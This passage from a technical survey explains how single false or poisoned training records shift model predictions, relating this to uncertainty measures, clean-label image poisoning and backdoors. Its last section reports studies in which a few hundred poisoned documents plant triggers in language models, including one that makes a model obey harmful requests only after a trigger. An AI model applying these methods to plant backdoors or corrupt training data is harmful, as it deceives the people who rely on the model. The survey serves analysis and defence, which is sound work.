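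That term explains why more data can make things worse, an effect Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. The average of $K$ independent errors shrinks as $K$ grows, but the largest of them grows. For normal noise, its expected square increases like $\log K$.

They demonstrated this in simulations with one input between −2 and 2. The first method fitted polynomials to nearby records, which averaged out much of the noise. A variant gave such extreme weight to the closest record that its curve passed through every record. On one test function, with 80 records and a fixed test input, the two methods had similar median squared errors, 0.072 for the first and 0.093 for the variant. When an attacker could move the input by 0.05, these rose to 0.158 and 0.827. On another function, with moves of up to 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 records cut the first method's error from 0.191 to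 0.121 but raised the variant's from 1.233 to 2.246.

A neural network showed a similar pattern as it fitted its data more closely. Peng and Yang trained it to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through 300 training records, its ordinary test error rose by 14 per cent, while its error against shifts of up to 0.1 in the inputs more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04.

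### Mistakes by human labellers

People don't mislabel images at random. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each label was the majority vote of three people. About 9 per cent of the labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and 40 per cent in CIFAR-100. They trained networks until they fitted every label, then searched for small changes to test images that caused errors. In both collections, random flips at the same rate made the networks less robust than the human mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

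The likely reason is that the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images tended to be unusual ones, whose labels a network predicts much worse if they are missing from its training data. Few test images resemble them, so few lie close to a wrong label. Paleka and Sanyal also construct a dataset in which half the inputs are concentrated in a few intervals and the other half are spread thinly over many. Uniform label flips make every interpolating classifier vulnerable, but if the same number of flips is confined to the thinly spread half, an interpolating classifier can have very little adversarial risk.

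Human mistakes can be more harmful than synthetic ones in other respects. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compared human errors on CIFAR-10 with synthetic errors that confused the same classes at the same rates, and found that the network often did not learn the synthetic errors at all. *AlleNoise* (2024) reports that text classifiers also memorised synthetic errors less than real ones. Paleka and Sanyal's networks had fitted every label, so this difference could not appear in their results. If training stops before the network fits every label, the correct labels of similar examples can outweigh an isolated random flip. They have less effect on human mistakes if people tend to misjudge similar examples in the same way, because those errors, like the thermometer's, are in the same direction and do not cancel.

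## What do the two cases imply for trusting a prediction?

For a single injected point, the same gain multiplies both an adversary's offset $\delta$ and the typical size $\sigma$ of zero-mean noise. In a linear model, this gain is $h/(1+h)$. If $\delta$ and $\sigma$ are the same for every test input, the predictions that an adversary can move furthest are also those that noise scatters most, so a bank needs only one list of its most fragile predictions. The same holds for the first-order formulas for neural networks, because both contain $v$.

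The two rankings can differ if the possible offsets vary between inputs. They do vary for class labels, where a more confident prediction allows the adversary a larger offset but limits zero-mean noise to a smaller one.

The errors still differ, because an adversary biases the prediction in a direction it chooses, while zero-mean noise adds only variance. This difference matters most when someone decides by comparing the prediction with a threshold.

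### Crossing a threshold

On the line fitted to five inputs, the gain at $z = 2$ is 0.375. Suppose a decision changes if the prediction there rises by at least 3. An adversary needs an offset of 3/0.375 = 8, which is certain to change the decision. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 4$ shifts the prediction with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a rise of at least 3 is two standard deviations or more and happens about 2.3 per cent of the time.

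Part of this difference comes from the size of the errors, since the adversary's offset of 8 is twice the noise's standard deviation of 4. With $\sigma = 8$, the noise is typically as large as the offset, but it crosses the threshold only 16 per cent of the time.

| Test input $z$ | Gain | Offset that reaches the threshold | Chance of crossing, $\sigma = 4$ | Chance of crossing, $\sigma = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
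| 0 | 0.167 | 18 | 0.0003% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.375 | 8 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 6 | 0.792 | 3.8 | 17% | 32% |

However large the noise, its chance of crossing stays below one half, because half of all draws push the prediction the other way.

The offset that an adversary needs is the distance to the threshold divided by the gain, so you need both numbers to tell which decisions are at risk. Suppose a bank lends to applicants who it predicts will repay at least 70 per cent of the loan, and its form accepts repayments of up to 100 per cent. An applicant with a prediction of 69 and a gain of 0.02 needs an offset of 50, but the form allows only 31. An applicant with a prediction of 20 and a gain of 0.6 needs 83, but the form allows only 80. An applicant with a prediction of 50 and a gain of 0.5 needs 40, so an invented borrower who repaid 90 per cent is enough to get the loan, even though the first applicant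 is closer to the threshold and the second has a higher gain.

### What a genuine measurement does

A high gain is not a defect in itself, because it also lets the model learn from a true record. After one new record at $z$, the prediction is a weighted average of the clean prediction, with weight $1/(1+h)$, and the new target value, with weight $h/(1+h)$. Suppose the linear model is correct and every honest target has independent noise with variance $\tau^2$. The clean prediction then has an expected squared error of $\tau^2h$, and a genuine measurement has one of $\tau^2$. Their errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the average is

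$$\frac{\tau^2h}{(1+h)^2} + \frac{\tau^2h^2}{(1+h)^2} = \frac{\tau^2h}{1+h} .$$

One genuine measurement divides the expected squared error by $1+h$. At $z = 2$, the error falls from $0.6\tau^2$ to $0.375\tau^2$. A bank that lowered the gain to protect itself from false records would also learn less from genuine ones.

A noisy point instead raises the expected squared error to $\tau^2h + \sigma^2h^2/(1+h)^2$. An adversary who picks the offset $\delta$ without knowing the clean prediction's error raises it to the same expression with $\delta^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$. By this measure, an adversarial offset and noise of the same size do equal harm. The two differ only at thresholds, or when more records arrive and the noise averages out.

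### Stated uncertainty after an injection

Statistical software usually reports a standard error alongside a linear model's prediction. If the noise variance $\tau^2$ is known, the stated variance is $\tau^2h$, which depends on the training inputs but not on their target values. An extra record at $z$ lowers the leverage there from $h$ to $h/(1+h)$, whatever its target value. The stated variance therefore falls by a factor of $1+h$ whether the record is a genuine measurement, a noisy point or an adversarial one. This is correct for the genuine measurement, because the expected squared error falls by the same factor. After a false record, the bank sees a smaller standard error even though the prediction is worse.

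The next table shows the effect of one noisy point when $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 10 and all the noise is Gaussian. Before the injection, 95 per cent of the model's 95 per cent intervals contain the true value.

| Test input $z$ | Stated standard deviation before | Stated standard deviation after | Actual standard deviation after | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
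| 0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 91% |
| 2 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 84% |
| 6 | 19.5 | 8.9 | 21.0 | 59% |

At $z = 6$ nearly all the damage comes from the fall in the stated error.

An adversarial point shifts the prediction by $(\delta/\tau)\sqrt{h/(1+h)}$ times its new stated standard deviation. The new 95 per cent interval excludes the clean prediction if the offset is at least $4.8\tau$ at $z = 0$, but only $2.2\tau$ at $z = 6$. An offset of $2.2\tau$ would not look suspicious at $z = 6$, because the clean prediction there is so uncertain that nearly a third of genuine measurements would differ from it by at least that much.

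In practice the noise variance is rarely known, and people estimate it from the residuals. The usual estimate, $\hat\tau^2$, is the sum of the squared residuals divided by $n-p$, the number of records minus the number of weights. Adding a record with offset $\delta$ raises that sum by $\delta^2/(1+h)$, so the new estimate is

$$\hat\tau'^2 = \frac{(n-p)\,\hat\tau^2 + \delta^2/(1+h)}{n-p+1} .$$

A large enough offset now gives itself away by raising the stated uncertainty. For the stated variance at $z$ to rise overall, the increase in $\hat\tau^2$ must outweigh the fall in leverage, which requires

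$$|\delta| > \hat\tau\sqrt{(1+h)\bigl(1+h(n-p+1)\bigr)} .$$

On the five-input line, this is $1.5\hat\tau$ at $z = 0$, $2.3\hat\tau$ at $z = 2$ and $8.8\hat\tau$ at $z = 6$. Where uncorrupted data are scarce, the line moves close enough to the false record to leave only a small residual, so the stated uncertainty falls even for offsets several times the ordinary noise.

Even when the stated uncertainty rises, it may not rise enough to cover the shift in the prediction. In the bank example, with 20 weights, 10,000 records and a leverage of 0.002, an invented borrower had to repay 5,080 per cent of a loan to raise a prediction from 70 to 80. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 30 points, adding that one record raises the estimate of their standard deviation to 58. The stated standard deviation of this applicant's prediction then rises from 1.3 points to 2.6, and those for all other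 applicants also roughly double. The 10-point shift is still 3.8 times the new standard deviation.

The jackknife, another estimate of the variance, avoids the problem for a single record. It deletes each record in turn, refits the model and adds up the squared changes in the prediction. Nodet and George (2026) adapt it to neural networks in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*. Deleting the injected point reverses the shift it caused, so the jackknife's standard deviation is always at least as large as the shift. This guarantee fails for two identical false records, because when either is deleted, the other keeps the prediction near its shifted value. At $z = 6$, two records with an offset of 8 shift the prediction by 7.1, but deleting either one moves it back by only 0.7.

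### Injection and the Laplace approximation

For a linear model, leverage determines both the stated variance and the gain. Schmitt and colleagues show that a similar link holds for neural networks. They compare the injection formula with the Laplace approximation, an old method for describing which parameter settings are plausible given the data. It treats these settings as normally distributed around the trained values, with a spread that depends on the curvature of the loss. The covariance matrix is $H^{-1}/N$, if the noise has variance 1. When the output is roughly linear in the parameters, its variance across the plausible settings is

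$$g^\top\Bigl(\tfrac1N H^{-1}\Bigr)g = v ,$$

where $g$ is again the gradient of the prediction. This is the same $v$ that gives the shift from an injected point, $\varepsilon\delta v$.

The earlier example with 100 records and two parameter directions shows why they agree. Along the nearly flat direction, the loss has a curvature of 0.001 and the output changes by 0.1 per unit. Plausible parameter settings have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100\times0.001}$, or 3.2 units, along this direction. The output therefore has a standard deviation of 0.32 and a variance of 0.1. An injected point with an offset of 1 pushes the parameters along the same direction with a force of 0.1. They move by $0.1/(100\times0.001)$, or 1 unit, which shifts the output by 0.1. Both the spread and the shift arise because the data constrain this direction only weakly.

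The shift is therefore proportional to the epistemic variance. If one prediction has twice the epistemic standard deviation of another, the same false record with a small weight moves it four times as far.

The Laplace approximation needs the assumptions behind the injection formula, and also a model that describes the data correctly and a single optimum with a quadratic shape, which neural networks generally lack. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using the injection interpretation when these extra assumptions fail. This helps because $v$ still describes the response to a false record, but it gives no reason to expect the prediction's actual error to be about $\sqrt v$.

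### Three matrices with different meanings

Schmitt and colleagues call any number of the form $g^\top\Sigma g$ a Delta Variance and consider three choices of the matrix $\Sigma$, each divided by $N$. With $H^{-1}$, the Delta Variance measures the response to an injected point. The other two choices use the Fisher information matrix $F$, estimated as the average outer product of each training example's loss gradient with itself. For squared loss, an example's gradient is its residual times the gradient of the output, so $F$ depends on how badly the model fits each example, whereas a linear model's Hessian depends only on the inputs.

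With $F^{-1}$, the Delta Variance measures how unusual a training step at $z$ would be compared with steps on the training examples. It is a Mahalanobis distance between gradients, and a large value suggests that $z$ lies outside the training distribution. With the "sandwich" matrix $H^{-1}FH^{-1}$, it approximates how much the prediction would vary if we randomly left out or reweighted training examples.

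The three matrices converge as the amount of data grows if the model describes the data correctly, including its noise. An example shows how they differ when it doesn't. Suppose a bank has 100 salaried borrowers, whose repayments have a standard deviation of 5 points, and 100 self-employed borrowers, whose repayments have a standard deviation of 20. The bank's model predicts each group's average and is trained with halved squared loss, which treats all records as equally noisy.

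| Quantity | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Delta Variance with $H^{-1}$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Delta Variance with $F^{-1}$ | 0.0004 | 0.000025 |
| Delta Variance with $H^{-1}FH^{-1}$ | 0.25 | 4 |
| Actual variance of the group's average | 0.25 | 4 |

One false record moves either average by the same fraction of its offset, so $H^{-1}$ gives equal values. But the self-employed average is much less certain because those borrowers vary more, and only the sandwich reflects this difference. $F^{-1}$ reverses the order and makes the self-employed average look more certain, because self-employed borrowers produce large gradients during training, which make another gradient in that direction seem less unusual. Resistance to a false record and epistemic uncertainty therefore rank predictions the same way only if the noise is about equally large everywhere.

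### The weather test

Schmitt and colleagues tested Delta Variances on GraphCast, a weather forecasting system whose neural network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. GraphCast forecasts up to ten days ahead by repeatedly feeding the network's predictions back into it. To save computation, the researchers retrained a smaller version with half as many layers and a 4-degree grid instead of a 0.25-degree one. They also trained a convolutional network for comparison. They used data from 1979 to 2013 for training, 2014 to 2017 for choosing settings, and 2018 to 2021 for testing.

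They then defined 126 quantities that someone might compute from a forecast. These included rainfall in a capital city one to five days ahead, the highest temperature in an area, and the cube of the wind speed, which relates to a turbine's power. With two networks, this gave 252 test cases, each with about 6,000 predictions to compare with the weather that followed.

The competing methods were an ensemble of ten separately trained networks and Monte Carlo Dropout with ten evaluations of one network. Three scores measured how well each method's uncertainty matched the errors:

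- how quickly the average error fell as the most uncertain predictions were removed;
- the correlation between the size of the error and the predicted standard deviation;
- the likelihood of the observed weather under a distribution whose variance was a constant plus a multiple of the predicted variance.

The ensembles scored best on average. Delta Variances gave similar results with the least computation, since they need one gradient per prediction, while the ensemble needs ten evaluations and ten training runs.

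This is good evidence that Delta Variances can flag predictions with large errors, but little evidence about injected points, since the experiment included none. Schmitt and colleagues used $F^{-1}$, for which their injection results do not hold, and kept only the diagonal of $F$, which leaves out interactions between parameters. They compared uncertainty with error, and much of the error in a five-day rainfall forecast comes from the weather's own unpredictability. None of the three scores tests whether the Delta Variance has the right size, because the first two don't depend on scale and the constant and the multiple in the third were fitted to earlier data.

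Learning a separate scaling factor for each layer's part of the matrix from validation data improved the results. This version is even further from the injection formula, because its matrix is partly fitted to the errors.

### Gradients without a matrix

The diagonal of $F$ needs a small added constant to prevent division by zero, and Schmitt and colleagues tried constants as large as a billion. With a very large constant, the entries are nearly equal, and the Delta Variance ranks inputs by the length of the gradient alone. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, deliberately make this simplification by replacing the matrix with the identity and using $g^\top g$, the squared length of the gradient.

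Their main reason is that outsiders rarely have a large language model's training data, and a matrix estimated from other data can be misleading. They fine-tuned a small language model to sort messages from 20 newsgroups, then estimated the matrix from messages on only one group of topics at a time. Each estimate understated the uncertainty on its own topics. The identity matrix preserved the ranking from the full data better, with a rank correlation of 0.979 compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for these estimates.

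The squared gradient length $g^\top g$ also helps determine how far one training step on an injected point alone moves the prediction. A step of size $\alpha$ changes the parameters by $\alpha\delta g$ and the prediction by about $\alpha\delta g^\top g$. The formula therefore describes a model that trains briefly on the injected point and doesn't train on the uncorrupted data afterwards, so it leaves out how much training on those data would reverse the change.

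In a linear model this omission is serious. The two loan applicants had leverages of 0.05 and 0.82 because only one combined income and debt in an unusual way, yet their gradients have the same length if the inputs are standardised. Injecting a record at $z$ lowers $\tau^2h$. It doesn't lower this estimate, but only because the estimate ignores the training inputs.

Grünefeld and colleagues compared the estimate with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples plausible parameter settings directly. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 in classification problems and was 0.81 on a non-linear regression problem. On that regression problem, the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature, reached 0.97, so the curvature matters in the setting closest to Schmitt and colleagues' definitions.

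They also tested whether the gradient length could predict which answers from four language models were correct. The score is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gradient length scored 0.52 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Adding a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability raised these to 0.61 and 0.63. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.69 and 0.55. A model's parameters can be well determined even when its answer is wrong.

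### Scarce data or noisy data

A prediction can be uncertain because similar records are few or because they disagree, as the example of salaried and self-employed borrowers shows. Nodet and George separate these causes by computing two variances for a network, using its gradients as the inputs to a linear model. The first variance assumes equal noise everywhere and is close to the Laplace approximation. The second is the jackknife, a kind of sandwich estimator, which also depends on local noise.

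They tested this on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, each grouped into two broad classes. In each run they removed one kind of item, such as bags, from the training data and gave another kind, such as trousers, random labels. The ratio of the two variances identified test images of the randomly labelled kind almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 for digits and 0.99 for clothing on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing. For the missing kind, both variances tended to be high, but the scores were only about 0.8 for digits and 0.7 for clothing.

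The ratio also predicted which test images the network would start to classify correctly after the random labels were corrected, with scores of 0.91 and 0.94. It could therefore help a bank decide whether to check its existing records of similar borrowers or collect more. But there were many random labels, spread across a whole category. A single false record in an otherwise empty region would combine both causes, because data there would be scarce and the only nearby target would be wrong.

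### How much change a prediction survives

All these methods estimate how uncertain a prediction is. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) instead measures how much the model could change before its prediction changes. This is closer to the threshold calculation above, which depended on the distance to the threshold as well as the gain.

They study classifiers that learn a joint distribution $p(c, f)$, the probability that a case has class $c$ and features $f$, and predict the class with the highest probability for the given features. To perturb such a classifier, they replace a share $\varepsilon$ of its learned distribution with any other distribution, as in Huber's contamination model. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest $\varepsilon$ that can change it. If the predicted class leads the runner-up by a joint probability of $\Delta$, the robustness is

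$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta} .$$

The proof uses the most damaging replacement, which puts all its probability on the test case's own features with the runner-up class. This is the distributional version of injecting wrongly labelled points at the test input. Detavernier and De Bock leave perturbing the training data to future work, but for a classifier that counts records, perturbing the data is equivalent to perturbing the distribution. Suppose a bank has 1,000 records, ten of which match the applicant. Eight of those borrowers repaid and two defaulted, so $\Delta = 0.006$ and the robustness is 0.00596. Adding six invented defaulters who match the applicant would produce a tie, and they would make up 6/1,006 of the enlarged file, which is also 0.00596.

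The measure differs from ordinary confidence because it uses joint probabilities. If only one past borrower matches an applicant, and that borrower repaid, the counting classifier gives a 100 per cent probability of repayment. But adding a single invented defaulter would create a tie, so the robustness is only about 0.001.

A second, local version applies to a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that features are independent within each class. It perturbs each of the classifier's probability tables separately, so the result is still a naive Bayes classifier. In simulations with training sets of 25 to 100 examples, both versions still identified reliable predictions when data were scarce or came from a shifted distribution, while measures of uncertainty did worse.

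Results on real data were more mixed. Across 14 datasets, Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, found that neither robustness nor uncertainty was clearly better for ranking predictions by reliability. A weighted average of the two rankings was usually best or a close second. In a larger comparison, Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, rejected the least reliable predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. Local robustness beat global robustness and six measures of uncertainty on six of 14 datasets for naive Bayes and on seven for generative forests, a probabilistic relative of random forests.

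They then reduced the training sets to 50 examples and gave each feature value a 20 per cent chance of being replaced with a random wrong one. Local robustness now did best on nine datasets for naive Bayes. This is one of the few tests here that corrupt the training data, though it spreads errors across all the inputs instead of putting a wrong label on one chosen input.

The exact numbers depend on what counts as a small change. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) extend the calculation to other measures of distance between distributions and find that robustness still indicates which predictions to trust. Nobody has yet extended the local version to neural networks.

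### Trying every target value at the test input

Two other methods deliberately add the test input to the training data. They pair it with each possible target value in turn, retrain the model, and check how well it fits that value.

Full conformal prediction uses this to build a set of plausible values. It retrains the model with each candidate value added at the test input, then compares the gap left there with the gaps at the training inputs. A 95 per cent set keeps the candidate unless its gap is among the largest 5 per cent. In a linear model, a candidate with offset $\delta$ leaves a gap of $\delta/(1+h)$. At a high-leverage input the fitted line follows the candidate closely, so even distant values leave small gaps and the set is wide. The set contains the true value with probability at least 95 per cent if the records and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries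 no information. An adversary who places a record at the test input breaks that assumption.

Predictive normalised maximum likelihood turns the same experiment into a single penalty. *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data* (2018) defines it by comparison with a hypothetical learner that also trains on the true target value. The method retrains the model with each candidate value in turn and takes the probability that the retrained model assigns to that candidate. These probabilities can add up to more than one, because each model was trained on the value it is scoring. Dividing by their total, $K$, gives a proper distribution, and $\log K$ is the penalty for not knowing the true value. The penalty is zero if no candidate changes the fit, and large if the fit moves to match whichever candidate is added.

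For linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance $\tau^2$, the total is an integral over all offsets:

$$K = \int \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\tau^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\tau^2(1+h)^2}\right)d\delta = 1+h .$$

The penalty is therefore $\log(1+h)$, which *A New Look at an Old Problem* (2019) derives in a different way. That paper treats a high penalty as a reason not to trust the prediction. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) writes the same penalty as $-\log(1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the leverage of the test input once it is in the training data. This leverage equals the gain.

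On the five-input line, the penalty is 0.18 at $z = 0$, 0.47 at $z = 2$ and 1.57 at $z = 6$. It depends only on leverage, so it has the same weakness as the stated variance of a linear model with known noise. Adding one false record at $z = 6$ lowers the penalty there to 0.58, whatever target value the adversary chooses.

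## How often does corrupting a single example work on trained networks?

If an attacker adds a wrongly labelled copy of the test image to the training data, a network trained until it fits every label will almost certainly give the image the attacker's label, as the exactly fitting rules described earlier do. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a straightforward attack for anyone who controls the labels.

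Most experiments on image classifiers therefore give the attacker less access, and the attacker usually can't write a wrong label or place an example exactly at the test input. How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on how much of the network is retrained and which test input the attacker picks.

### Altering one training photograph

Koh and Liang attacked Inception v3, an image classifier pretrained on a large collection of photographs. They froze all of it except the top layer, which they retrained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. The retrained classifier correctly labeled 591 of 600 test images. For each of these 591, they used influence functions to look for invisible changes to the training photographs that would flip the prediction.

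For 335 test images, or 57 per cent, changing one of the 1,800 training photographs was enough to flip the prediction. Changing two was enough for 77 per cent, and changing ten was enough for all but one.

The altered photograph kept its correct label, was not a copy of the test image, and replaced an honest example instead of being added to the training set. The attack still relied on leverage, which is high in directions in which the training data hardly varies. Koh and Liang found that the attack moved photographs in such directions. The pixels changed by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a photograph and the centre of its class, but the features that the frozen layers pass to the top layer changed by about as much as the corresponding average distance in feature space. Koh and Liang expect the attack to get harder as the training set grows.

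Corrupting one training example can also change predictions on several inputs. In a separate test, altering a single training photograph to target 30 pictures of Koh's dog flipped 16 of the predictions. The photograph showed both a dog and a fish, and the model's prediction was less confident for it than for any other training example.

### Frozen layers and full training

Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and task, but added a photograph to the training set instead of altering one. The added photograph might show a dog, correctly labelled "dog", but changed imperceptibly so that the frozen layers gave it almost the same features as a particular test image of a fish. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 test images they targeted, each in a separate experiment. Median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6 per cent, while accuracy on the whole test set fell by an average of only 0.2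 percentage points from 99.5 per cent.

The top layer receives only the features, so the added dog is nearly indistinguishable from the target fish with a wrong label. This is close to the ideal case of a point placed at the test input. The top layer also has 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it can fit the added dog exactly, and here it classified the target as a dog too. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the perfect score to this surplus of weights and warn that such a score is not generally possible.

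They then attacked a smaller network on CIFAR-10 in which every layer could change. They added one image of a frog whose features matched those of an aeroplane, but the retrained network still recognised the aeroplane. Retraining had changed the early layers so that the added image's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the aeroplane's stayed where they were. The boundary between the two classes hardly moved, whereas with frozen layers it had rotated by 23 degrees on average, because the network had no other way to fit the added image.

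Full training protects the target here because the network can learn to separate two different images that it had confused. It couldn't separate the target from an exact copy, since identical inputs produce identical outputs. So the failure of a single disguised image doesn't show that a fully trained network would resist a wrongly labelled copy of the test input.

Shafahi and colleagues needed to add about 50 images, each with a faint overlay of the target, to succeed under full training. These images made the network mistake a bird for a dog in about 60 per cent of trials. They ran only 30 trials at each setting, so that figure has a standard error of about 9 points. When they tried to pass off aeroplanes as frogs, adding 50 images worked for 53 per cent of randomly chosen targets and for 70 per cent of the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

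### Some test images are much easier targets

Xu and colleagues argue that average success rates don't show how much targets differ. They mainly tested an attack called gradient matching, which alters training images so that training on them moves the parameters in roughly the same direction as training on a wrongly labelled copy of the test image would. This imitates the effect of injecting that copy, but without changing any labels. But the attack needs many images. At their usual budget of 1 per cent, they altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and then trained the network from scratch.

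The attack was tested on 100 aeroplane images, with the aim of making the network classify each image as each of the nine other classes. Each combination of image and target class had eight training runs. The average success rate was 79 per cent. The attack succeeded in all eight runs for 59 per cent of the combinations, and in fewer than 40 per cent of the runs for 17 per cent of them.

To predict which images are vulnerable without attacking them, Xu and colleagues track how networks classify each image during training. They train 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each and record each network's prediction for the test image after every pass. The image's ergodic prediction accuracy is the share of these 4,000 predictions that are correct. It is close to 1 if most networks classify the image correctly from early on, and lower if the predicted class keeps changing.

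Among three pictures of cars, the attack succeeded 22 per cent of the time against one with a score of 0.999, 90 per cent against one with 0.678, and 99 per cent against one with 0.028. For aeroplanes, it succeeded 47 per cent of the time against the 50 images with the highest scores and 94 per cent against the 50 with the lowest.

Part of this gap may be trivial, because a clean network usually gets the lowest-scoring images wrong. If it already gives the answer the attacker wants, the attack counts as a success even though it changed nothing. Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations for this reason when they tested their finer measures.

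The network's confidence at the end of training is a much worse guide to whether an attack will succeed. In one comparison, 91 per cent of attacks succeeded on a group of aeroplane images with an average final confidence of 99.99 per cent, but only 47 per cent succeeded on a group with an average of 99.85 per cent. Final confidence reflects only how far one trained network's prediction is from changing, while predictions from many networks at many stages of training also give some idea of its gain, or how easily it moves.

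Ergodic prediction accuracy requires the true label and gives the same score whichever wrong class the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues offer three other measures:

- The dominant prediction score replaces the share of correct predictions with the share that went to the most common class, so it doesn't need the true label.
- The poisoning distance is the size of the smallest single training step, on the test image with the attacker's label, that makes a clean network predict that label.
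- The budget bound is a lower limit on the share of poisoned data needed for training to settle at the parameters which that step produces.

The poisoning distance directly tests the effect of a wrongly labelled point at the test input, but it leaves out the other training data, which would pull the parameters back. The gradient length in the previous section leaves out the same data. The budget bound does use the training data, but it applies to only one set of parameters that would produce the error, and an attacker might reach another set with a smaller budget.

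For each of the ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong class to induce with the hardest. The poisoning distance and the budget bound each ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten true classes, and both ranked them incorrectly for horses. The differences were usually small compared with the spread between individual images, so neither measure is reliable for a single image.

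The measures based on training separate extreme groups well, but across 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images the correlation between ergodic prediction accuracy and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. For another attack, bullseye polytope, it was −0.51. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, the ranking sometimes reversed, with gradient matching succeeding 66 per cent of the time against high-scoring images and 25 per cent against low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, which makes predictions during training too erratic to be informative.

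They also varied the budget for the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring images in CIFAR-10.

| Altered training images | Success against the ten lowest-scoring images | Success against the ten highest-scoring images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | not tested |
| 125 | 98% | not tested |
| 500 | 100% | 64% |
| 1,000 | not tested | 78% |
| 2,500 | not tested | 73% |

Altering 50 images worked about as well against the easy targets as altering 2,500 did against the hard ones, so the choice of target can matter more to a defender than the number of corrupted examples.

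Attacks can still fail often when the early layers are frozen. Xu and colleagues also tried the method of Shafahi and colleagues on a network in which only the top layer was trained, using 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. With 25 corrupted images, or 1 per cent of the training set, it succeeded against 28 per cent of low-scoring targets and 1 per cent of high-scoring ones. Bullseye polytope succeeded against 95 and 50 per cent respectively. The method of Shafahi and colleagues probably did worse here than on dogs and fish, where it always succeeded, partly because this network, a ResNet-18, normally passes only 512 features to its top layer, which is generally too few to fit 2,500 images exactly.

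### One record that plants a trigger

Unlike the attacks above, a backdoor works only if someone later adds its trigger pattern to the test input. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* that one training record can plant a backdoor in a linear model, even if the attacker doesn't know the rest of the training data.

The simplest case is an input that the honest data never use. Suppose a bank's form has a field for income from abroad, and every past borrower entered zero. Ridge regression gives this field a weight of zero, since any other weight would incur a penalty without improving the fit. The attacker adds a borrower with the value $a$ in this field, zeros everywhere else, and full repayment, recorded as 1. If the model has no intercept, its clean prediction for this record is 0, so the offset is 1. With a ridge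 penalty $\lambda$, the leverage is $a^2/\lambda$, and the retrained model's prediction for the record is

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+\lambda} .$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 3$, this is 0.9, and the field's new weight is 0.3. An applicant whom the bank expects to repay 20 per cent can now raise the prediction to 100 per cent by entering 2.67 in the field. Applicants who leave it at zero get the same predictions as before. The formula doesn't include the number of honest records, because they all have zero in that field.

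The general proof also covers directions that the honest data use. It assumes that the target values and the model's outputs are bounded. The attacker must know the size of the dataset, and the mean and variance of the total length of the honest inputs along the chosen direction. The injected record must be large enough to outweigh that total, which normally grows with the number of records. If it is, the trigger works with a probability as close to 1 as the attacker likes. Ordinary predictions may also change, but Peinemann and colleagues bound the resulting error.

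They tested the attack on four public datasets, adding one record along the direction in which the data varied least. The trained models gave the attacker's chosen answer for every test input with the trigger. The effect on ordinary inputs was small. The mean squared error in predicting motor impairment from voice recordings rose from 0.165 to 0.166, and accuracy fell from 82.9 to 81.8 per cent for spam and from 92.5 to 92.4 per cent for phishing websites. They also propose that one record is enough for any machine-learning model, but have proved this only for linear regression and linear classification.

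This result doesn't help an applicant whose form is final, since the injected record in the example above leaves their prediction unchanged.

### Triggers in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded random text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

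The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but poisoning them took no more documents. For the larger models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

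This seems to conflict with the linear results, where more honest data make a prediction harder to move. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution, but this can't explain the fine-tuning result, where the model stayed the same size. Another possible reason is that clean text, like the bank's forms with the unused field, doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract what the model learns about the trigger. If so, the result would not carry over to a question that the clean text already answers many times.

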